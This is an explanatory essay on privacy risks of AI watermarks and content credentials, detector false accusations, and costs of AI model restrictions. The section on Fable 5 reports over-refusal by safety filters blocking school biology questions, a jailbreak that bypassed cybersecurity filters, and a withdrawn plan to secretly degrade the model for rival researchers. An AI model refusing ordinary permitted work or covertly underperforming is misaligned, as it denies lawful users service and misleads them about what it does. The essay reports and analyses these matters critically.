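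A vendor could reduce the conflict by deleting the pictures and keeping only a scrambled version of the document number. If a banned user showed the same passport again, the software would scramble its number and find a match. The scrambling would need a secret key. Without one, a thief could scramble every possible nine-digit number until the results matched, which would take a laptop about 17 minutes at a million tries a second. A banned user with a second document could still get through. Catching that person would mean keeping a face template, which a thief could use to search for them elsewhere.

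## Whether watermarks and content credentials expose people

A mark on a photo, recording or essay travels with the file, so anyone who receives the file may be able to read the mark, whereas an identity check leaves a person's details in a vendor's database. A detector has to read the content itself to find a watermark, while a content credential is easier to read and can hold much more information about the person who made the file.

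### A signal in the words or pixels

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a text watermark the company is adding to its new models. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several good candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", it could write either "overcast" or "grey", and it normally uses a random number to choose. With the watermark, that number comes from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices look as random as before, but someone with the key can check whether they follow it.

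In a simplified version of the check, the key gives every candidate word a score between 0 and 1, and the model picks the higher-scoring of two equally good words. The words chosen by a person writing without the key will score 0.5 on average, while the model's will score about 0.67, the average of the higher of two random numbers. A person would reach 0.67 by luck in fewer than one in 100 million texts with 100 such choices, but in about one in ten texts with only five.

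Anthropic warns that detection works poorly on short passages. It also works less well on factual text and code, where there is often only one right word. Proofreading also leaves little trace. If Claude changes ten words in a 500-word letter, the average score rises to about 0.503, but chance alone commonly moves it four times as far.

The watermark shows that Claude probably helped produce the text. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor the key contains information about the user, their organisation or their chats. Readers have to trust the company on this, because a company that gave each account its own key could produce text that looked exactly the same. In August 2026 Anthropic said it would soon open a detection service to others.

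Pictures have room for more hidden information than text does. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google marks the images its AI systems generate. One neural network changes the finished picture too slightly for people to see, and another learns to detect the changes even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. When the paper appeared, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, and only trusted testers could use its verification service.

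The image watermark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that the detector reads out. A version for Google's partners holds 136 bits. Thirty-three bits are enough to give everyone alive a different number, so a 136-bit payload could identify an account even if error correction used many of the bits. Gowal and colleagues want payloads to distinguish between models and between customers of the same watermarking service, and they mention other researchers' designs that give each user a number. Someone looking at the picture can't tell whether it carries a payload or what the payload identifies.

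### A signed record

A content credential under the open standard, C2PA, usually sits in the file's metadata. The process works like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI tool writes a list of statements about the file, such as which device captured it and what edits someone made.
2. The tool calculates a hash of the content, which will no longer match if the content changes, and adds it to the record.
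3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate from an authority that vouches for the key.
4. Other software checks the signature and the hash, then displays some or all of the record.

*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, lists information that a content credential can include, such as GPS coordinates, the date and time, the camera and lens, the areas that someone cropped, and the creator's name or cryptocurrency wallet. Viewers typically see a short label, but other organisations that handle the file can read any information that hasn't been removed. Some credentials contain very little. When Claude produces an image file, Anthropic attaches a credential that records only that Claude made or processed it.

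Even a record without a name can link a person's files. Paquin explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026) that anyone can connect all the files signed with the same certificate. Google's Pixel 10 phones, which began to support the C2PA standard in 2025, avoid this by using a new certificate for each picture. Strangers then can't tell that two pictures came from the same phone, though the authority that issued the certificates still can. Paquin built prototypes of two methods that would hide the signer even from the issuer. One uses the same kind of zero-knowledge proof as personhood credentials, but existing checking software can't read the result.

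### Who scans, and what they learn

A reader who doubts a picture can check that one file. If the mark means only "made by AI", the person who posted the picture loses little except the chance to pass it off as a photograph. However, a platform that scans every upload checks everybody, including people whom nobody suspects. Gowal and colleagues designed their detector to run far more often than the software that adds the marks, because they expect social networks, search engines and collectors of training data to use it on most of what people share.

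When a platform scans a public post and finds a mark showing only that it was made by AI, it learns little about the person who posted it, since it already has the post and the account that uploaded it. A mark that identifies the person's account at the AI company can expose more. Someone who posts a satirical picture of a mayor under a pseudonym may have given that company a card number or a passport, so the mark could be used to link the picture to their real name.

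| | The mark means "made by AI" | The mark identifies an account |
|---|---|---|
| A reader checks one file | The reader learns how someone made the file | The reader may learn that two files have the same maker |
| A platform checks every upload | The platform can label or hide AI content, including lawful satire | The platform can connect pseudonymous posts with an account elsewhere |

Scanning for watermarks is mild surveillance when the mark is generic and the post is public, but it is serious when the mark identifies a person. Private messages would be a harder case even with a generic mark, because the platform would have to inspect messages it might otherwise never read.

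A company may be able to trace an image to a user even if the watermark doesn't identify them. Google explored keeping a database of fingerprints, short numerical summaries of the images it generates, so that it could recognise them later. The law firm PLMJ notes that the European code on marking AI content presents fingerprinting and logging as complementary tools. If the log also records which account requested each image, the company can trace the image to that account's user.

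People who check files can also reveal information about themselves. Companies keep watermark detectors secret because anyone with a copy could adjust a picture until the detector missed the mark. People therefore usually have to send the file to the company, which learns that somebody has doubts about it. Checking a content credential requires no secret, so a program on the person's own computer can do most of the checking. But some programs contact a server to fetch the record or confirm that a certificate is still valid, and the server can log who checked which file, when and from where.

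### People who never used AI

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses on video, examined these risks in a July 2026 report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. The report uses seven invented scenarios to work out what a hostile government or other opponent could do with the system. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of them at length.

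In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad, intending to stay anonymous, but her name is attached to the file.

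Content credentials can also identify a source without containing a name. Suppose a human rights group sends footage of war crimes to monitors after removing every identifying detail it can think of, but the record still shows which tool signed it. If the group uses the same tool to publish under its own name in safer countries, a hostile state can match the two. The match proves little if 10,000 people in the region use the tool, but if only 20 do, and only one group among them investigates war crimes, it identifies the group almost as surely as a name would.

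Readers can be at risk too. The intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk mentions a scenario in which someone misses out on a job because they verified content that the government considered ideologically unsuitable.

These stories can't show how often such things happen, but they rely on features that exist, and the World Privacy Forum found similar worries among people who had used the standard. An election specialist who tested it on an observation mission feared that metadata identifying a particular phone and its owner could lead to persecution. WITNESS doesn't want to abandon the technology. In the organization's *Trustworthy by Design*, infrastructure manager Jacobo Castellanos calls for systems that both authenticate content and protect the people who make it.

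### How optional the optional parts are

According to an explainer from C2PA, the coalition behind the content credentials standard, adding a record is voluntary and the core standard does not cover human identity. People who want their name included can add it through an extension, and users can remove sensitive fields. In the explainer's example, someone films police violence at a protest, and a human rights organisation removes the details that would identify the person filming. The rest of the record still helps the footage serve as evidence in court.

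That is a good answer for a careful organisation with the right software, but it does less for WITNESS's filmmaker, whose program made the choice for her. C2PA tells developers to get clear consent before their products start collecting data, but it can't force them to. The coalition removed the identification of people from its core standard in January 2024, and a new working group took up the subject the following month. That group's extension, which can draw on government documents and social media accounts, attached the filmmaker's name.

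Removing fields has limits as well. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard record must contain at least one statement about an action, such as creating or opening a file, and the World Privacy Forum found that users can't remove these statements. When somebody removes a field, the record notes the removal and usually the type of information removed. A court may need to know that, but a border guard looking through a journalist's photographs could also see that somebody had removed the locations.

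A person could instead delete the whole record, which many social networks already do when they strip metadata from uploads. C2PA regards this as a weakness and addresses it with a watermark or fingerprint that can lead software back to a copy of the record in cloud storage. If the filmmaker's program had made such a copy, even taking screenshots of her own video might not remove her name. The World Privacy Forum found few of these cloud stores when it finished its research in mid-2025, but the danger will grow if they become common.

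Deleting the record may also make a file look suspicious. C2PA's explainer says that "maybe" people should distrust media that has no record, but that nobody should judge a file on that basis alone. That advice is sensible, but platforms may not follow it once most professional pictures carry a record.

In the conference talk *Provenance Without Surveillance*, Meta engineers Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi (2026) suggested ways to reduce these risks. They distinguished pictures that AI generates from scratch from photographs that people take and then edit with AI. The label on a generated picture needs to include little more than the fact that AI made it. An edited photograph may carry the place, time and device of the original, so developers of AI labelling tools have to decide which of those details to pass on. The speakers recommended collecting less data, showing each party only the fields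 it needs, and limiting how long anyone keeps the data.

### What the laws require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text those systems generate, in a form that software can detect. According to Mondaq's summary, the duty does not cover tools that assist with editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Models on the market before August have a transition period.

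The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting the duty, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August. It calls for several layers of marking because, as Tech Policy Press explains, no single technique meets all the Act's requirements. The law firm Freshfields reports that the final version calls for signed and time-stamped metadata, and for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

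IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, believes that only C2PA meets the criteria for metadata. It also quotes the code, which encourages companies to leave out privacy-sensitive information and to keep any that is necessary, or that a user asks for, separate from the AI label.

The European rules don't require anyone's name, which supports the reply that identity is optional fairly well, but two weaknesses remain. A company with a log of requests could match a time stamp to a user, even though the time stamp itself is not personal. The code also asks signatories to keep the marks they find on other people's files. That is harmless if software stores the AI label separately from personal details, but if the two are mixed together, a cautious platform might keep everything.

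California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers image, video and audio systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment, AB 853, postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026. Providers must include a hidden disclosure in their output that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool, which may not display data that could reasonably be tied to a particular user. Providers may not keep personal information about people who use the tool, apart from contact details they volunteer. These rules address much of WITNESS's worry about readers, at least for the providers' own tools.

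The amendment also affects people who don't use AI. From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data in what users post and may not knowingly strip the parts that don't identify anyone. A platform that used to protect users by deleting all metadata can still delete a photo's location but will have to keep its AI label. Cameras and phones that manufacturers first produce for sale in California from 2028 must by default add a hidden record of the maker, the device and the time, though the owner can turn this off. The law does not require a name or a location. But a default that the owner had to find and switch off exposed WITNESS's filmmaker.

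WITNESS is more worried about a law that would make journalists register with a national authority before their work can carry a trusted record. The standard would allow this without any change. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires such registration. China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, come closer. A user there can ask for AI content without a visible label, but the provider must then log who received it and keep the log for at least six months.

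### When the marks disagree

Watermarks and content credentials can also mislead the people who rely on them. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that the same picture can carry both a watermark identifying it as AI-generated and a valid signed record describing only human editing.

Researchers generated 500 pictures with an open image model and hid a 256-bit watermark in each. They then signed two records for every picture. One stated that AI had created it, and the other described an edit in a photo program and left out the field that would have disclosed the AI, which the standard permits. All 500 misleading records passed the cryptographic check. When the researchers submitted one of the pictures to the coalition's public verification website, the site described it as AI-generated or human-edited depending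 on which record was attached. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate, because the researchers had issued their own.

The watermark remained readable after the team compressed the pictures, cropped them, or simulated a screenshot. A program that read both marks together sorted all 3,500 test images correctly. But the test used one strong watermark that the researchers controlled, and a weaker one might not survive ordinary editing. They also tested only still images and didn't try the systems that platforms use to moderate uploads.

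Checking both a picture's watermark and its content credentials would mean more scanning, though it seems an improvement. A reader's software can check the credentials, which are a signed record, by itself, but it may have to send the picture to the watermark's owner to check the watermark. Governments and platforms that want more reliable labels will have to accept the extra scanning or find a way to run detectors privately.

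*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard for signed records lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the integrity check, so someone could change those parts without invalidating the record. Marks can also incriminate the wrong party. Gowal and colleagues discuss attackers who forge a watermark to make a company appear responsible for a damaging image, and the specification for naming creators warns that someone could copy a person's signed identity onto illegal material. Defences have been designed against both attacks, but an innocent person would still struggle to dispute a mark that most people trust.

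### Accusations without a watermark

People have more often had to defend themselves against detectors that don't use a watermark. Companies such as Pangram don't have AI developers' watermark keys, so their software looks for features that are common in machine-written prose but can also appear in a person's writing. Anthropic gives the example of frequent use of the word "quietly".

AI detectors have been especially likely to misjudge people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that Chinese speakers had written for a language test. On average the detectors wrongly attributed 61 percent of them to AI, though they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with smaller vocabularies write more predictably. When the researchers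 had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the error rate fell to about 12 percent.

Detectors have since improved a great deal. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the detector Pangram hardly ever flagged human writing as AI-generated in passages of medium length or longer. But institutions don't always use the best tool, and even a 1 percent error rate would flag 10,000 of every million honest essays.

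Some universities have treated a detector's score as evidence of misconduct. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct allegations in 2024, about 90 percent of which involved AI, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC. The university said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Not every dismissed case was a detector's mistake, and some guilty students may have been cleared for lack of proof. Students waited months for a decision, sometimes with their results withheld while they applied for jobs. The university said it stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

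A watermark would avoid most of these errors, because a long passage written without the key almost never matches it by chance. Some honest people would still be open to accusation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark after Claude cleaned it up or translated it. Anthropic's account suggests that light corrections would rarely register but confirms that translations carry the mark, since Claude chooses every word. If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the English text will be marked. The detector would correctly indicate that Claude was involved, but a journal editor might wrongly conclude that Claude did the research. Techdirt raises the same concern about disabled people who use AI to help them write.

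A watermark check also can't clear someone accused of using AI. Anthropic says that its detector can't confirm that a person wrote a text or recognise the work of another company's model, so a student with a clean result might still have used ChatGPT. Accused students are left to show how they worked. In 2025, the *New York Times* reported on a University of Houston-Downtown student who received a zero because of a Turnitin result and later had the grade restored. She recorded her screen for 93 minutes while writing another assignment.

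## What restrictions on AI models cost their lawful users

A student wrongly accused because of a detector can still use an AI model. Other measures determine who may use a model, which requests it will answer, and how long the developer keeps a record of the conversation. In June 2026 a government order cut all of Anthropic's customers off from its two most capable models for almost three weeks.

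### An order that nobody could apply

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters meant to stop it from helping anyone attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of organisations for finding and fixing software flaws.

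On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two of the company's models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

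*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. The letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. Anthropic tested the findings and concluded that the danger was minor, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. It argued that if a finding like this were enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release a new one.

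The company made that assessment itself and had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted. If so, officials had tried a milder request first, but customers still had no warning.

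Developers and governments had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure, among other things, how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools already allow. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, which Bove put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

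The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Americans lost the models too because nobody could tell which users it covered. The obvious remedy is to identify those users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It urges companies to consider which of their staff and contractors are foreign nationals, and whether any of them reach a controlled model through other software. An engineer from India who works in Chicago might unknowingly use a sales program that sends requests to Fable, and the employer would have to establish both the engineer's nationality and the program's use of the model.

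Existing identity checks would not be enough for a developer to obey a similar order without closing its model. Anthropic's check accepts a driving licence, which usually doesn't show nationality. The developer would probably need passports, which many Americans don't have, and it would have to keep a record of who is a citizen. Even a perfect check would turn away every foreign user with a lawful purpose, because the order itself excludes them.

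### The safety margin

Even when the models are available, filters stop them from answering some requests. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model usually replies instead. When one triggered for developers using Fable 5 through its programming interface, the request failed unless they had set up a weaker model to take over.

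A classifier can't identify a user's purpose with certainty, so its developers have to choose how strictly it blocks requests. Suppose people send a million questions about computer security, and 1,000 of them come from attackers. A loose setting that blocks 90 percent of the attackers' questions and 1 percent of the rest would stop 900 questions from attackers and refuse 9,990 from lawful users. A strict setting that blocks 99 percent and 10 percent would stop 990 and refuse 99,900. The strict setting stops 90 more questions from attackers and refuses 89,910 more from lawful users, or 999 for each additional attacker's question it stops.

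That may be worthwhile if one of the 90 would have shut down a hospital and most of the people who are refused lose only a few minutes, but not if the attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because of the margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter usually gains only harmless help. Anthropic thinks this happened in the Amazon case.

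During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Programmers therefore returned to a model that refused them more often, because of a finding that Anthropic considered minor.

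### How often the filters refuse

Anthropic told users at launch that the filters triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* points out that this is not an error rate, and reports that the company did not immediately respond when asked to quantify refusals. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, collects several figures that independent testers produced soon afterward, and an unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, adds another. All of these figures predate the stricter coding filter.

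| Who measured | What they counted | Share the filters refused or redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks from ten general tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long, multi-step tasks | About 35% |
| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | 120 exam questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

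The figures differ mainly because the testers asked about different subjects. The unsigned test used 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects. The filters blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked only 11 of the 15 in virology, a subject much closer to the danger they are meant to prevent. Fifteen questions is a small sample, but a filter that blocks every high-school biology question in it isn't separating schoolwork from weapons research. None of the test's computer security questions were blocked, whereas almost all of Vals AI's were, perhaps because exam questions cover concepts and Vals AI set more practical tasks.

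An average of under 5 percent can therefore be accurate even if a biology teacher finds the model nearly useless, just as a bot detector with a low average error rate can repeatedly block people who use privacy tools. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Blocking the giraffe question on Fable 5 protected nobody, because anyone could get it answered by Opus 4.8.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and by August it had rewritten the filter's rules and cut biology interruptions by about 85 percent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

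Cybersecurity filters improved too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool will see about 60 percent fewer interruptions from these filters per session than with Fable 5. Some of that reduction came from a change of policy rather than better filters, because Anthropic now lets everyone use the model to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them.

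The filters also made the model harder to study. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 percent to 56 percent, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Both scores are valid, but customers whose work involves biology need the lower one when deciding what to buy. Some evaluators also had to search log files to find out which model had answered.

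Those users could at least discover that a filter had intervened. At launch, Anthropic also planned to secretly make Fable 5 less effective for people developing rival frontier models. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted its estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected, and the company apologised and made the limits visible, as *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* recorded the next day. A researcher who doesn't know about a limit can't appeal against it, and may publish the poor results it causes as a fact about the model.

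Visible refusals can also cost users money. Anthropic bills customers for some requests that its filters block before the model writes anything, including biology requests. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but someone with an ordinary biology question may also be charged for a refusal.

### Looser filters for vetted users

People can apply for looser filters if the current ones keep blocking their legitimate work. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) supports this approach, arguing that cyber defenders should have broad access to advanced abilities, with more access for those who have shown themselves more trustworthy.

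Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws, and both organisations and individuals on paid plans can apply. Red Team Access covers writing exploits and carrying out authorised attacks to test systems' security. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Only organisations can apply for the higher two levels, which have limits of 75 and 25 users respectively. Everyday tasks such as reviewing code and patching known flaws need no approval.

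Individual applicants must pass Anthropic's identity check, which excludes people who have no documents or won't give them to a vendor. Independent researchers who pass stay on the lowest level, regardless of skill. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to write an exploit to prove it is serious, since companies may otherwise dismiss the report.

A small security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised credential in its own name, such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates, and a recent report or client reference. A freelancer who has just started a company would struggle to meet these requirements. Approval at first covers only the firm's own systems, so the firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, even though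 testing clients' systems is its business. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks, but says demand has made the wait longer.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more levels in April. Individuals can apply, but OpenAI forbids approved users from extending their access to customers, and it considers, among other factors, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A bank or a large software company can show that ability much more easily than someone who looks for bugs in their spare time.

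Access also depends on location. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of American organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others. Caution about some countries is reasonable, but a bank in Nairobi runs much of the same software as a bank in New York, and an attacker can use a flaw in that software against both.

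AppSec Santa (2026) gives a small example of these limits in practice. The writer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help explain part of a worm that targeted Claude Code itself. The tool refused and linked to the verification programme. Malware analysis now falls under Defense Access, so the writer could probably get help today by showing a document and letting Anthropic keep a record of the work. That is a small burden for a professional, but someone whose own computer has just been infected may not want to wait two days for approval.

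### Who reads the conversations

Filters check requests as they arrive, but some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. Anthropic therefore requires that the prompts and answers of Fable users, including business customers, be kept for 30 days. Anthropic says that its staff cannot read them by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers can when, for example, an automated system flags possible harm.

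The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because data retention would have exposed its private questions. The retention rule probably changed little for people using the consumer apps. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that a chat stays in a user's history until they delete it, and that the company may store it for up to 30 days after that. Businesses with agreements that nothing would be stored, such as law firms and hospitals, lost more.

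Anthropic has since allowed eligible businesses to use Fable with no data retention for now, and later to store the data on cloud systems they control, though it still runs its filters on all their traffic. This is an improvement, and it suggests that the company does not consider it essential to keep every customer's data on its own servers for 30 days. A freelancer who handles equally confidential material on a personal plan doesn't have the same option.

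OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan ChatGPT conversations for possible threats, and trained staff who read each flagged conversation and its context. Staff may dismiss the flag, ban all of the user's accounts, or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police, even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time.

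OpenAI's earlier announcement that it "may refer" cases of imminent serious harm to law enforcement caused an outcry, which Al-Sibai covered for Futurism. A report could prevent a shooting, but the policy burdens people who describe violence without intending any, such as novelists or someone venting about an abusive relative. OpenAI tries to allow for this by having a human read the conversation before anyone calls the police. But its account doesn't give the number of reports or how many led police to visit innocent people.

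A company can contact the police about a user without a judge reviewing the evidence first, but police who request a user's conversations face a stricter test. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires American authorities to get a warrant or its equivalent to obtain what a user wrote, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The company normally tells the user before it hands anything over. Anthropic also requires valid legal process, with a similar exception.

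So far, companies' own scanning has probably led to far more reports than police demands have. Anthropic received two government requests for conversation content in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and supplied data for both. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the US centre that handles child sexual abuse material, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). More than four-fifths came from matching files against known illegal images, which rarely produces errors. Another 2,018 came from software that looks for previously unknown images, where mistakes are more likely and an innocent parent could be accused of a terrible crime.

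Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, or about 3.5 percent, and won 42,000 of the appeals, a little more than one in ten. Applying that rate to every ban would give an estimate of 1.2 million mistakes, which is almost certainly too high, because operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal. The 42,000 successful appeals probably undercount the mistakes, since some wrongly banned users will have given up or gone to another company.

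### Whether the limits made release possible

Anthropic has answered complaints about its filters by saying that it would otherwise have held Fable 5 back from general use for weeks or months while it refined the biology filter. Compared with that delay, hardly anyone was worse off, since programmers got the model earlier and biology students got answers from the weaker model they would have been using anyway.

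The alternative is believable, because earlier in 2026 Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to a selected group, and it released Fable to the public only after adding more filters. The June order also gives some idea of what happens when a government distrusts a model's safeguards.

But the reply justifies broad filters better than it justifies one this crude. With only 120 questions, an anonymous tester found that the filter refused every school biology question in the test. Anthropic could have run the same test before launch. Within two months it removed most of the biology interruptions, and it says it kept its protection against dangerous research. Some of the filter's margin improved safety, but users also had to put up with refusals that came from unfinished work.

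The argument, like the general case for identity checks, is weaker for models that people could already use freely. Anthropic's verification programme covers its Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, so a security researcher may have to show an identity document to use an ordinary model for their work.

An early release also doesn't help people who are still waiting. Students waited about two months to use Fable 5 for biology. Professional biologists now have a separate verification programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, but the company has set no date for giving access to those who can't qualify.

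## How a proposal should count the harm it may cause

Protective measures against AI can have side effects, such as Fable 5's refusals to answer school biology questions. Regulators, courts and product reviewers already have methods for finding a measure's side effects before anyone adopts it. Four of these methods suit measures against AI, though none would catch every harm.

### One risk for another

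The most general method is risk-risk analysis, which John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book about health and environmental policy. The target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger the measure itself creates. When someone takes aspirin for a headache, the headache is the target risk and stomach bleeding is a countervailing risk. The analyst estimates both risks and compares them by how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, how many people it would affect, when it would happen, and how good the evidence is.

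Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. Protective measures against AI include examples of all four combinations.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset: a filter that keeps a library catalogue online blocks some of the students who use it | Risk substitution: an identity check protects a customer from fraud but leaves a copy of their passport with a vendor |
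| Other people | Risk transfer: a well-defended site pushes crawlers onto a site with no defences | Risk transformation: a newspaper blocks the Internet Archive to protect its income, and historians lose the record |

When the same people bear both the risk a measure reduces and the risk it creates, someone can at least ask them whether the trade is worth it, which is impossible with a historian who will want a deleted article in 2046. Graham and Wiener also look for "risk-superior" moves, which reduce both risks. Replacing a login wall with an anonymous token would be one.

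The method depends on numbers that often don't exist. Sites rarely know how many people they turn away, and analysts may be tempted to leave out the loss of being able to read unobserved because it is hard to quantify. In 2002, the law professors Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued that regulators who used the method looked for harmful side effects and overlooked helpful ones, which biased the results against regulation. A fair assessment of 404 Media's email requirement would therefore include the subscribers it brought in as well as the readers it put off.

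### Necessity and proportionality

Courts that apply human rights law start from what a person loses, and make the government justify taking it. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar rule. Judges usually work through four points:

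1. The measure has a basis in law and pursues a legitimate aim.
2. The measure can help to achieve that aim.
3. No milder measure would achieve the aim as well.
4. The gain is worth the loss, even if the measure passes on the other points.

In the 2014 case Digital Rights Ireland, the EU's top court struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. But they objected that the directive covered people with no connection to crime and set no proper limits on who could see the records. A European law that required AI developers to identify every user and keep those records would probably run into the same objection.

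The court allows some identity measures. In 2024 it accepted that EU national identity cards could carry two fingerprints, although it declared the regulation invalid because lawmakers had used the wrong procedure. The regulation limited how long the issuing office could keep its copy of the fingerprints, which made the measure much easier to defend than a permanent database.

This method is the most likely of the four to catch a blanket measure where a narrower one would do. But it mainly restrains governments. A shop that turns away GrapheneOS phones or a publisher that blocks an archive doesn't have to satisfy it. It is also slow. The court struck down the EU's directive on communications records eight years after its adoption in 2006. The third point is also weaker than it looks. A government can nearly always show that its blanket measure catches a few more offenders than the milder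 one, so the milder one does not achieve the aim quite as well. Judges then have to decide the case on the fourth point, which means deciding how much loss of privacy is justified to catch those extra offenders.

### Assessments for personal data

European data protection law puts a similar duty on companies. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, such as the large-scale use of face templates. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out safeguards. If a high risk would remain, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts. It must also revisit the assessment when the risk changes.

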